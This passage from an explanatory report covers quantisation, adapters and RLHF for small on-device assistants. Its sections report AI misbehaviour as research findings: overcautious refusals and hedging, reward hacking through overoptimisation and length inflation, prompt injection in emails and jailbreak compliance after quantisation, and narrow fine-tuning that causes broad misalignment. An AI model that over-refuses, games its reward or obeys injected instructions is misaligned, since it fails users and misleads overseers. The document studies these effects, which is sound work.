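At 3.5 bits, the model still met nearly all the conditions it had met before, but lost almost a quarter of its AlpacaEval score. This suggests that compression does more damage to the qualities people prefer in an answer than to the model's ability to meet conditions a program can check. The mathematics scores complicate that reading, because they also fell sharply even though a program can check those answers too. IFEval's conditions may be easier to meet, since a summary can stay under 50 words even if it gets the day wrong.

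The tests also differ in sensitivity. A slightly worse answer usually still passes IFEval, but it can lose a close comparison on AlpacaEval. The gap between the two results is real, but the table exaggerates it because a relative loss looks larger when the starting score is low. If the uncompressed model had won 25% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, keeping 76.7% of that score would mean winning about 19%, a loss of about six percentage points. The loss on IFEval was at most 1.6 points.

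Apple shipped the 3.7-bit version. Its recovery adapter restored more than half of the lost AlpacaEval score, compared with more than three quarters at 3.5 bits. On IFEval, compression to 3.7 bits lowered the score slightly more than compression to 3.5 bits did, and the model with the adapter beat the original, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

In 2025, Apple combined 2-bit quantization-aware training with recovery adapters. The on-device model's score fell from 85.1 to 82.3 on IFEval and from 67.8 to 64.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Apple's server model, compressed to about 3.6 bits per weight, lost 0.8 points on MMLU and gained 1.1 on IFEval. Apple published no AlpacaEval score for either compressed model. Its graders compared the compressed on-device model with rivals' models, but Apple reports no comparison with the 16-bit version, so the effect of 2-bit weights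 on people's preference for the model's answers is unknown.

Google also uses QAT for Gemma 4. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, its mobile format mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights, which shrinks the text part of E2B from 4.6 GB to 0.8 GB and that of E4B from 9.0 GB to 2.3 GB. Google released these versions two months after the original models. Its announcement, *Gemma 4 QAT models*, says that simulating quantisation during training minimises the loss of quality. According to Android Authority, Google also claims that these versions outperform models quantised after training. The technical report calls the effect on quality minimal but gives no scores for the quantised versions.

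### One shared model, many adapters

Apple uses the same kind of adapter to specialise its model for individual features. The 2024 design keeps one frozen model of about 3 billion parameters on the phone and gives each task its own adapter, which typically takes up tens of megabytes at rank 16. When the user moves from summarising an email to rewriting one, the phone can swap adapters without reloading the shared model. Storing a separate full model for each of dozens of tasks would take more than a gigabyte per task.

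Each feature's adapter starts as a copy of the recovery adapter, and the feature's developers train it further on their task. The phone therefore needs no extra memory for the recovery step. Because an adapter corrects one set of frozen weights, it doesn't work with another. Apple's 2025 toolkit lets app developers train their own rank-32 adapters, but they have to train a new one for each version of Apple's model.

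Human feedback mostly enters through the shared model. Apple wanted that model to have a baseline of safe and helpful behaviour so that each feature wouldn't need its own RLHF. It found that better general post-training improved every feature and repeated this finding in 2025, but gave no figures either time. The finding is plausible because an adapter has few weights and adjusts behaviour that the shared model already has.

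### The summarisation adapter's grades

Apple's 2024 model summarised well in general, but Apple found it hard to make the model strictly follow its designers' specifications for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. Apple trained an adapter on summaries written by its larger server model, and included examples to stop the small model from obeying instructions inside an email.

Apple's full-time graders, all with degrees in writing-related subjects, then rated each summary good, neutral or poor on composition, comprehensiveness, faithfulness to the source, following the specification, and harmfulness. A summary counted as good only if it was good on all five, and as poor if it was poor on any. The table shows the percentage of good summaries, followed by the percentage of poor ones.

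| Model | Emails | Messages | Notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model with adapter | 71.3 / 7.2 | 63.0 / 15.9 | 74.9 / 10.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 70.9 / 4.5 | 51.1 / 18.3 | 60.9 / 12.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 44.7 / 12.0 | 32.8 / 31.4 | 56.6 / 18.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.1 / 12.8 | 21.3 / 35.3 | 27.7 / 48.3 |

Apple's model clearly beat models up to more than twice its size at summarizing messages and notifications. On emails, it matched Gemma-7B's share of good summaries but produced more poor ones. The grades don't show how much the adapter contributed, because Apple didn't include its own model without one. Apple had also trained the adapter on its own specifications, which gave its model an advantage over general-purpose models. Even so, about one in six of its message summaries was poor.

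### Refusals after quantisation

Benchmarks such as IFEval don't test whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) audited 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality rose or dropped by about two points at most. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all ten.

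Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text when rounding weights to 4 bits. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model quantised with GPTQ. The other three used 2-bit or 3-bit formats from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Its 4-bit to 8-bit formats changed the refusal rate by less than three points, so the number of bits alone doesn't explain the losses.

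Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. Simple 4-bit rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%, as judged by a language model. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19 percentage points, plus or minus about 14.

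The other test used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. Rounding to 4 bits lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate from 45.0% to 34.8%. The model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test, and none of the three models changed significantly at 8 bits.

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. The random errors shifted the two affected models in both directions, with an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors appeared to reverse each shift, and doubling the errors made it larger. So the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding errors rather than their size. When the errors were half their real size, Llama's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of complying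 with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points, which a standard check of text prediction could easily miss.

The two studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions refused 21 to 23 points less often, while Kaya's GPTQ version complied with jailbreaks about five points less often and the AWQ version showed no clear change. The studies used different prompts, and their different conversions would have produced different rounding errors. The studies agree on llama.cpp's main 4-bit format, since Kaya found no significant shift in either model tested with it.

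Neither study covers QAT, which both Apple and Google use. QAT could preserve refusals better if its training data includes them. Google reports minimal policy violations for all sizes of Gemma 4 but doesn't say whether it tested the quantised versions.

### When an adapter changes more than its task

Training an adapter can change behaviour far outside its task. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained adapters for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then asked the adapted model about unrelated pictures. A language model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question and didn't measure refusals.

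The average score was 1.4 before training, 39.1 with a rank-8 adapter, 70.7 at rank 128 and hardly higher at rank 256. On questions without pictures, the rank-8 adapter scored only 1.2, so a developer who tested it on text alone would have missed the problem. The score on those questions was 41.2 at rank 128.

Gulati and Raval also report serious damage when only a tenth of the training data was harmful. However, their result for that run, 39.12 ± 1.51, is identical to their result for the rank-8 adapter trained only on harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples reduced the rank-128 model's score to 40.8, still far above its score before the harmful training.

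A higher-rank adapter sometimes does less damage. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code and found that rank-1 adapters caused more misalignment on other subjects than rank-64 ones when both had learned the task. The higher-rank adapters learned the insecure coding more precisely, with less effect on everything else. The study attributes this to the 32-billion-parameter model and didn't see it in smaller ones, so Gulati and Raval's result is the better guide for models that run on a phone.

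Training on harmless data can also make a model worse. Gulati and Raval cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning data weakened a model's safety. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), adapters that taught models to use a set of tools also lowered their scores on general multiple-choice questions. Gemma 4 E4B kept about 80% of its original score, and Qwen3-4B kept 61%. Gemma planned best with the tools at adapter rank 32, but lower ranks preserved more of its general knowledge.

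Apple's design limits this kind of damage because the shared weights never change. If a tool-use adapter makes the model worse at general questions, the loss lasts only while that adapter is loaded. Apple also adds safety-related examples to the training data of its own adapters and uses separate guardrail models to check the model's inputs and outputs. Its framework for app developers has built-in guardrails too, so an outside developer's adapter isn't the only protection against harmful output.

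## How the training changes what a small assistant does

### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

RLHF became the standard way to train assistants after OpenAI showed that it could matter more to users than a model's size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called them InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was about 135 times as large.

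About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test supplied the human feedback. OpenAI used example answers to about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons and is much faster than judging each pair separately. Reinforcement learning with PPO then used 31,000 prompts without labels. OpenAI trained every assistant against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was more than four times the size of the smallest assistant.

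Raters liked InstructGPT most, followed by models given only instruction tuning, GPT-3 prompted with worked examples, and plain GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85% of the time and over prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, those are reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.9, so a good prompt closed about half the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Raters still preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 when GPT-3 had that prompt.

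Two checks make the result more convincing. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The preference also held on prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3, even though those prompts should have favoured GPT-3.

But the small InstructGPT model won on the prompts people sent to OpenAI's models in 2021 and 2022. About 57% of these asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions, so the result doesn't mean that the small model knew more. Summarising and rewriting, two of a phone assistant's main jobs, made up 11%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the small model was slightly less truthful than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger InstructGPT models improved.

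The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the small model had been through instruction tuning too. The large model it was compared with was a base model, but a phone assistant in 2026 competes with large models that have had the same kinds of training as the small one.

### The alignment tax

InstructGPT's training had a cost, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". After PPO, scores fell on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting its original base-training text:

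$$J(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{base}}}\big[\ln \pi(x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the usual reward minus the KL penalty, and $\gamma$ sets how much the old text counts. Raising the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it reduced the reward a lot and never fully restored reading comprehension.

Whether RLHF lowers a model's benchmark scores depends on the model's size, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team trained seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before, and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF raised the average for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models and lowered it for the smaller ones, in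 some cases severely. Tests of Python programming showed the same pattern. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), also found that lighter interventions helped more as models grew.

Some of this loss in accuracy probably came from how the models were trained and tested. Raters had compared answers written almost entirely by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model had seen little text like a small model's. The format of the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The KL penalty was tiny, with $\beta$ at 0.001, so drifting 100 nats reduced the reward by only 0.1. OpenAI had mixed base-training text into its feedback training, but Bai and colleagues did not. Even so, raters found models less than a fiftieth of the largest one's size more helpful after training,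 although those models lost accuracy on benchmarks.

Later evidence about small models is indirect. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. Between instruction tuning and DPO, its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.7% on MMLU and from 76.2% to 84.3% on school-level word problems, but fell by one point on a set of hard reasoning tasks. These scores show little loss of ability, but the model is at least twice the size of those on phones, and the comparison leaves out any loss during instruction tuning.

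Apple's results support the same conclusion. When it chose better prompts for RLHF in 2025, its model's scores rose 7% on AlpacaEval, and also 5% on competition mathematics and 7% on graduate-level science questions. The 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* doesn't give the size of the model in that experiment.

Preference training doesn't have to reduce a small model's general ability, though narrow training still can. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on chat, its mathematics score fell by 12 points. Developers now commonly include mathematics and other checkable tasks in the same training, which should protect those skills but not ones that nobody rewards or tests.

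### What Apple's graders preferred

Apple's graders preferred RLHF to instruction tuning alone by 16 to 9, which is the most direct evidence about the method from a company that ships on-device models. RLHF won 64% of decided comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(16/9), or about 0.58. Unlike the InstructGPT comparison, this one starts from a model that already follows instructions, so it measures what the preference stage adds. Apple reports the result in its discussion of multilingual training and doesn't specify whether it applies to the on-device model, the server model or both. It also doesn't report the number of ties.

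AFM 3 Core won 66% of its decided comparisons with the 2025 model. Between the two, Apple scaled up base training, expanded the later stages and developed the new model family with Google, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from human feedback. The similarity to the 64% for RLHF is probably a coincidence, since the opponents and prompts were different.

Apple described its evaluation method most fully for the first generation, in the 2024 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Several graders judged each pair of answers to 1,393 prompts without knowing which model had written which. The on-device model beat the somewhat larger Phi-3-mini by 47.7% to 28.1% but lost to Llama-3-8B by 38.3% to 29.7%. Those tests used the model at 16 bits per weight and without adapters, whereas the phones ran a compressed version, usually with an adapter for the task.

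In 2025 human graders favoured Apple's on-device model over Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3n, and Apple calls it "competitive" with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Apple considers human grading a better guide to users' experience than some benchmarks that use language models as judges. But graders compare answers to a fixed set of requests, and a model can do well on those and still fail on unusual ones.

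### Conditions the model has not practised

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, and Apple's first on-device model met 85.7% of the benchmark's individual conditions.

Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on the 25 kinds of condition in IFEval. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of condition, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They added these conditions to requests from real chatbot conversations, which they had kept out of public datasets. Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on IFBench.

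The researchers deliberately made the new conditions hard, so the gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. A training experiment gives better evidence. They trained a model on limits between 20 and 40, such as "at most 30 sentences", then tested it on limits between 1 and 20. It did worse than a model trained on the same range as the test. A model trained on a wider range that included 1 to 20 did about as well as the same-range model or better. Training on some numbers evidently doesn't teach a model to apply the rule to all numbers.

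Researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on a mix of IFEval's conditions and 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench. A program checked each answer and supplied the reward.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| The same, after training on conditions | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model, after training on conditions | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 | 15.3 |

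Training on varied conditions also helped the models meet new ones. But it made Tülu's answers less appealing, and its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. The reward measured only whether an answer met the conditions, so the model learned to prioritize them over the task. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, it would avoid repetition even if that made the recipe unusable. The most extreme case was the Qwen model, which started as a base model with no instruction tuning. It ended with the best IFBench score in the table but was almost useless as an assistant. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a preference reward model's score to the programmatic reward.

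Conditions in real requests are often harder to check than those in IFEval. *LIFT* (2026) notes that IFEval and IFBench apply every condition to the whole answer, while a user may want bullet points in one part and plain prose in another. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses FollowBench alongside IFEval. FollowBench's conditions get harder step by step and cover style and situation as well as format. A language model has to judge the FollowBench answers, which brings back some of the uncertainty that IFEval avoids.

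Requests that take several steps are another hard case. Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *TinyLLM*, tested small models on calling functions, both in single requests and over several turns:

| Model | Single requests (%) | Several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2, 3 billion | 88.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 82.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 80.0 | 16.9 |
| xLAM-2, 1 billion | 72.4 | 8.4 |
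| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 67.8 | 1.4 |

A 0.6-billion-parameter model completed two thirds of single requests but almost none of the longer tasks. Errors add up over turns, since a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes five in a row only a third of the time. The 3-billion-parameter xLAM-2, which is specialized for function calling, did better than the larger general-purpose Qwen3. The exact figures are uncertain because other tables in the paper list some of the same scores for different models.

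### Instructions inside the email

Apple's first on-device model tended to follow instructions inside the text it was meant to summarise. For example, if an email moves Tuesday's meeting to Thursday and ends with "Please send me three topics for the agenda," a good summary reports the new day and the request, but a model with this fault writes three topics instead.

Training a model to follow instructions can lead it to obey commands inside an email it was only asked to work on. The model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, usually in the same user turn. Nothing in the network marks one sentence as a command and another as material to work on, so the model has to learn the difference from examples. In ordinary instruction data, a command in the user's turn is nearly always one to carry out. If that is true of 99% of examples, a model can get those right by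 obeying every command it finds, and the remaining 1% does little to teach it the difference. Raters' comparisons can strengthen the habit, because they too mostly reward answers that do what the prompt asks.

To remedy this, Apple added its server model's summaries of such texts to the summarisation adapter's training data. If a developer adds 1,000 of these summaries to the 1,000 examples above, following instructions blindly is right only about half the time, so training strongly favours distinguishing the user's request from the text. Apple doesn't explain why the server model didn't have the fault, but a larger model may learn the distinction from fewer examples.

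Apple also trained the adapter to withstand malicious questions hidden in the text, an attack known as prompt injection. It hasn't reported how often the fault occurred before or after these changes, and its 2025 report still lists prompt injection among the risks of such models. The new training examples protect only features that use the summarisation adapter. The problem matters more when the assistant can operate apps. Apple's developer framework stops the model from inventing tools or arguments, but instructions in a stranger's email can still lead it to issue a correctly formed command.

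### Refusals, hedging and tone

Training a model to be helpful does not by itself teach it to refuse. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when it could cause harm. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when prompted to be as biased as possible.

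Bai and colleagues trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness and found that the two goals conflict. A reward model trained only on comparisons for helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of data worked, but small reward models were more sensitive to the balance. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the largest.

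Early versions of Bai and colleagues' assistant became too cautious, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any unhappiness. The researchers traced this to how they had collected the data. To find weaknesses, they had asked raters to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful of two replies. These comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a difficult request, and the model could easily score well by refusing. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

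Apple trains its models on safety together with many other tasks. More than a tenth of the data for its 2024 models was adversarial or concerned safety or sensitive topics. Graders found violations in 7.5% of the on-device model's answers to over a thousand adversarial prompts, compared with 13.6% to 51.3% for five open models. A model that refused every request would have no violations, so Apple also had graders compare answers for safety and helpfulness together. Its model won those comparisons too. Neither test measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, which is what most users would notice.

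Hedging is a milder form of caution. When the largest InstructGPT model was asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that the result couldn't be predicted accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favor hedging, even where the answer was obvious, because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

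Reward models can also make the opposite mistake. Bai and colleagues gave their reward model two replies to a question about American elections. One was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a confident, detailed explanation with wrong numbers. The reward model strongly preferred the second. Whether training makes an assistant more or less willing to admit ignorance therefore depends on what the raters could see and what they were instructed to value.

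The training made models more faithful to the text they were given. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come only from the input, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A phone's summariser needs this kind of accuracy most, but the figures combine all three model sizes, so the smallest may have gained less.

The tone changes too. Bai and colleagues asked their models to complete sentences about people of different races and religions. After RLHF, the completions were more positive about every group, but it was less clear whether the differences between groups had shrunk.

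### Fewer different answers

A base model given the same prompt ten times may produce ten different answers, while an assistant trained on preferences tends to repeat itself. In the best-known study of this effect, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar prompts better than instruction tuning did but made their answers less varied. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites several later papers on the same problem, including one by Murthy, Ullman and Hu on the loss of conceptual diversity and one by GX-Chen and colleagues that attributes the problem to the KL-penalised objective itself.

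The formula for the best policy under that objective shows how this can happen. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose there are three good summaries of an email, and the reward model scores them almost equally. With $\beta = 0.05$, the result is

| Summary | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.885 |
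| Second | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.105 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.010 |

The entropy falls from 1.08 to 0.39 nats, which is equivalent to going from 2.9 equally likely answers to 1.5. A difference of 0.1 in reward, which most readers wouldn't notice, has almost eliminated two good summaries. A larger $\beta$ would keep more of them, but also more bad answers.

When Bai and colleagues tested for gender bias, their trained models were less than a tenth as likely as the untrained ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, which left too few such answers to measure the bias reliably. This narrowing of answers also affects the model's confidence. The probabilities a base model gives its answers often match how frequently those answers are right, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that RLHF can destroy this match by shifting probability towards answers that were already likely.

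The loss of variety hardly matters for a notification summary, since the user sees only one. It matters more when someone asks for five ideas for a birthday party or three ways to word a difficult message. It could also matter for problems where a program can try several answers and keep one that works. Bai and colleagues' largest coding model still did better after RLHF, even with 100 attempts per problem, so its narrower range of programs included enough that worked. Cui and colleagues' distilled students, by contrast, solved fewer distinct problems than the original model.

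## Overoptimisation: when a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Preference training usually improves a model's answers at first, and the reward model's score rises with them. If training continues long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving and eventually get worse. This is overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

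Suppose raters prefer complete summaries of emails, and these are usually longer in the preference pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs may learn to give a slightly higher score for every extra word. This does no harm while summaries grow from 8 words to 20, but the score is still rising at 80 words, when the summary may be longer than the email.

Overoptimisation can happen even when every label is right, because optimisation produces answers unlike those used to train or test the reward model. A reward model can be equally accurate on training pairs and held-out pairs and still give higher scores to worse answers during optimisation. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data of the same kind. Wrong labels are also a separate problem. If raters prefer a confident summary that gives the wrong day, even a reward model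 that learned their preferences perfectly would reward the mistake. Drift from the reference model alone isn't overoptimisation. An assistant that starts every summary with "In short" has drifted, but if its score and quality are unchanged, it hasn't exploited the reward model.

### A large reward model in place of people

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers throughout training, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as the better one. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels.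 They then optimised instruction-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

They tried both best-of-$N$ sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With each method, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

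$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation counteracts the rise. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$N$, the slope of the curve is $1 - 0.4d$, so the gain peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The divergence for best-of-$N$ is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so the peak occurs when picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

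| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes early. Sixteen samples give 79% of the largest possible gain, and 60,000 are hardly better than 64.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 nats, and falls to zero at 148 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$N$ for the same amount of optimisation, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to the other.

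The researchers chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curves with two effects. The first is noise. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, both follow a bell curve, and both vary equally from answer to answer. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in true quality, because the other point is error. This noise makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make quality fall. The second effect, which causes most of the fall, is that patterns the reward model has learned stop holding for unusual answers, as with the 80-word summary.

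Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked higher. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many labels did much better than making four passes over the same labels, which did no better than a single pass.

### What this means for a small assistant

Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores of their 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and that the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. The larger policy gained less from the training because it started with better answers.

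A small assistant therefore has more to gain from preference training, but its size doesn't protect it from overoptimisation. How far a developer can safely train it depends mainly on the reward model, which is another reason to use a reward model larger than the assistant. The evidence on policy size is limited because the researchers compared only two sizes.

DPO may be riskier for small models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result because in DPO the policy serves as its own reward model, so a small policy also means a small reward model.

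### Later tests of the curves

Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall with models that would fit on a phone. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a policy and a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters each and a gold model with 6.7 billion. *PIRA* (2025) used 1.5 billion each for the policy and proxy and 7 billion for the gold model.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the task as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of $M$ draws is on average no more than $\sqrt{2 \ln M}$ standard deviations above the mean, and $M$ comparisons can only provide information about the answers they include. The achievable gain should therefore grow roughly as

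$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ \mathrm{KL})}$$

Under this rule, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about a quarter, and the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow by 4.6 nats.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each test prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact square-root form. The researchers didn't train the assistant, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

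All of these studies used a model in place of human judges, so they measure how a small network fails to copy a large one. The two networks may share blind spots that people don't have. Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented route to overoptimisation. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

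Suppose short answers score 0.20 and long ones 1.00, and a model writes 80% short answers. Its average reward is 0.36. After training, it writes 80% long answers, and both kinds score 0.05 more than before. The average reward is now 0.89. Only 0.05 of the 0.53 gain, or about 9%, came from anything other than the shift to long answers.

The table shows the results for the three datasets. The win rates are against the instruction-tuned model, with OpenAI models as judges.

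| Source of preferences | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (WebGPT) | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes (Stack Exchange) | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Generated by a model (RLCD) | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers close to a target length. The rule did about as well as the learned reward models. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the rule did and won only 48% of comparisons.

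The preferred answer was the longer one in only 56% to 63% of pairs, yet the correlation between reward and length was 0.55 to 0.72. Length is easy to learn, and the reward models were most confident on pairs where length predicted the label. Balancing the data by length had mixed results. The Stack Exchange assistant wrote shorter answers than before training, and judges preferred them to those from standard PPO. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

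Newer reward models don't all favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models picked the correct solution to school-level word problems. An older model built on DeBERTa was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. A 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model had the opposite bias, scoring 67.5% when the correct solution was wordy and 79.3% when it was concise. A developer therefore has to test the particular reward model before correcting its length bias.

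Training can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the Arena-Hard benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. An answer of that length would fill more than half of the context window of about 4,000 tokens that a developer reported for Apple's smaller on-device model.

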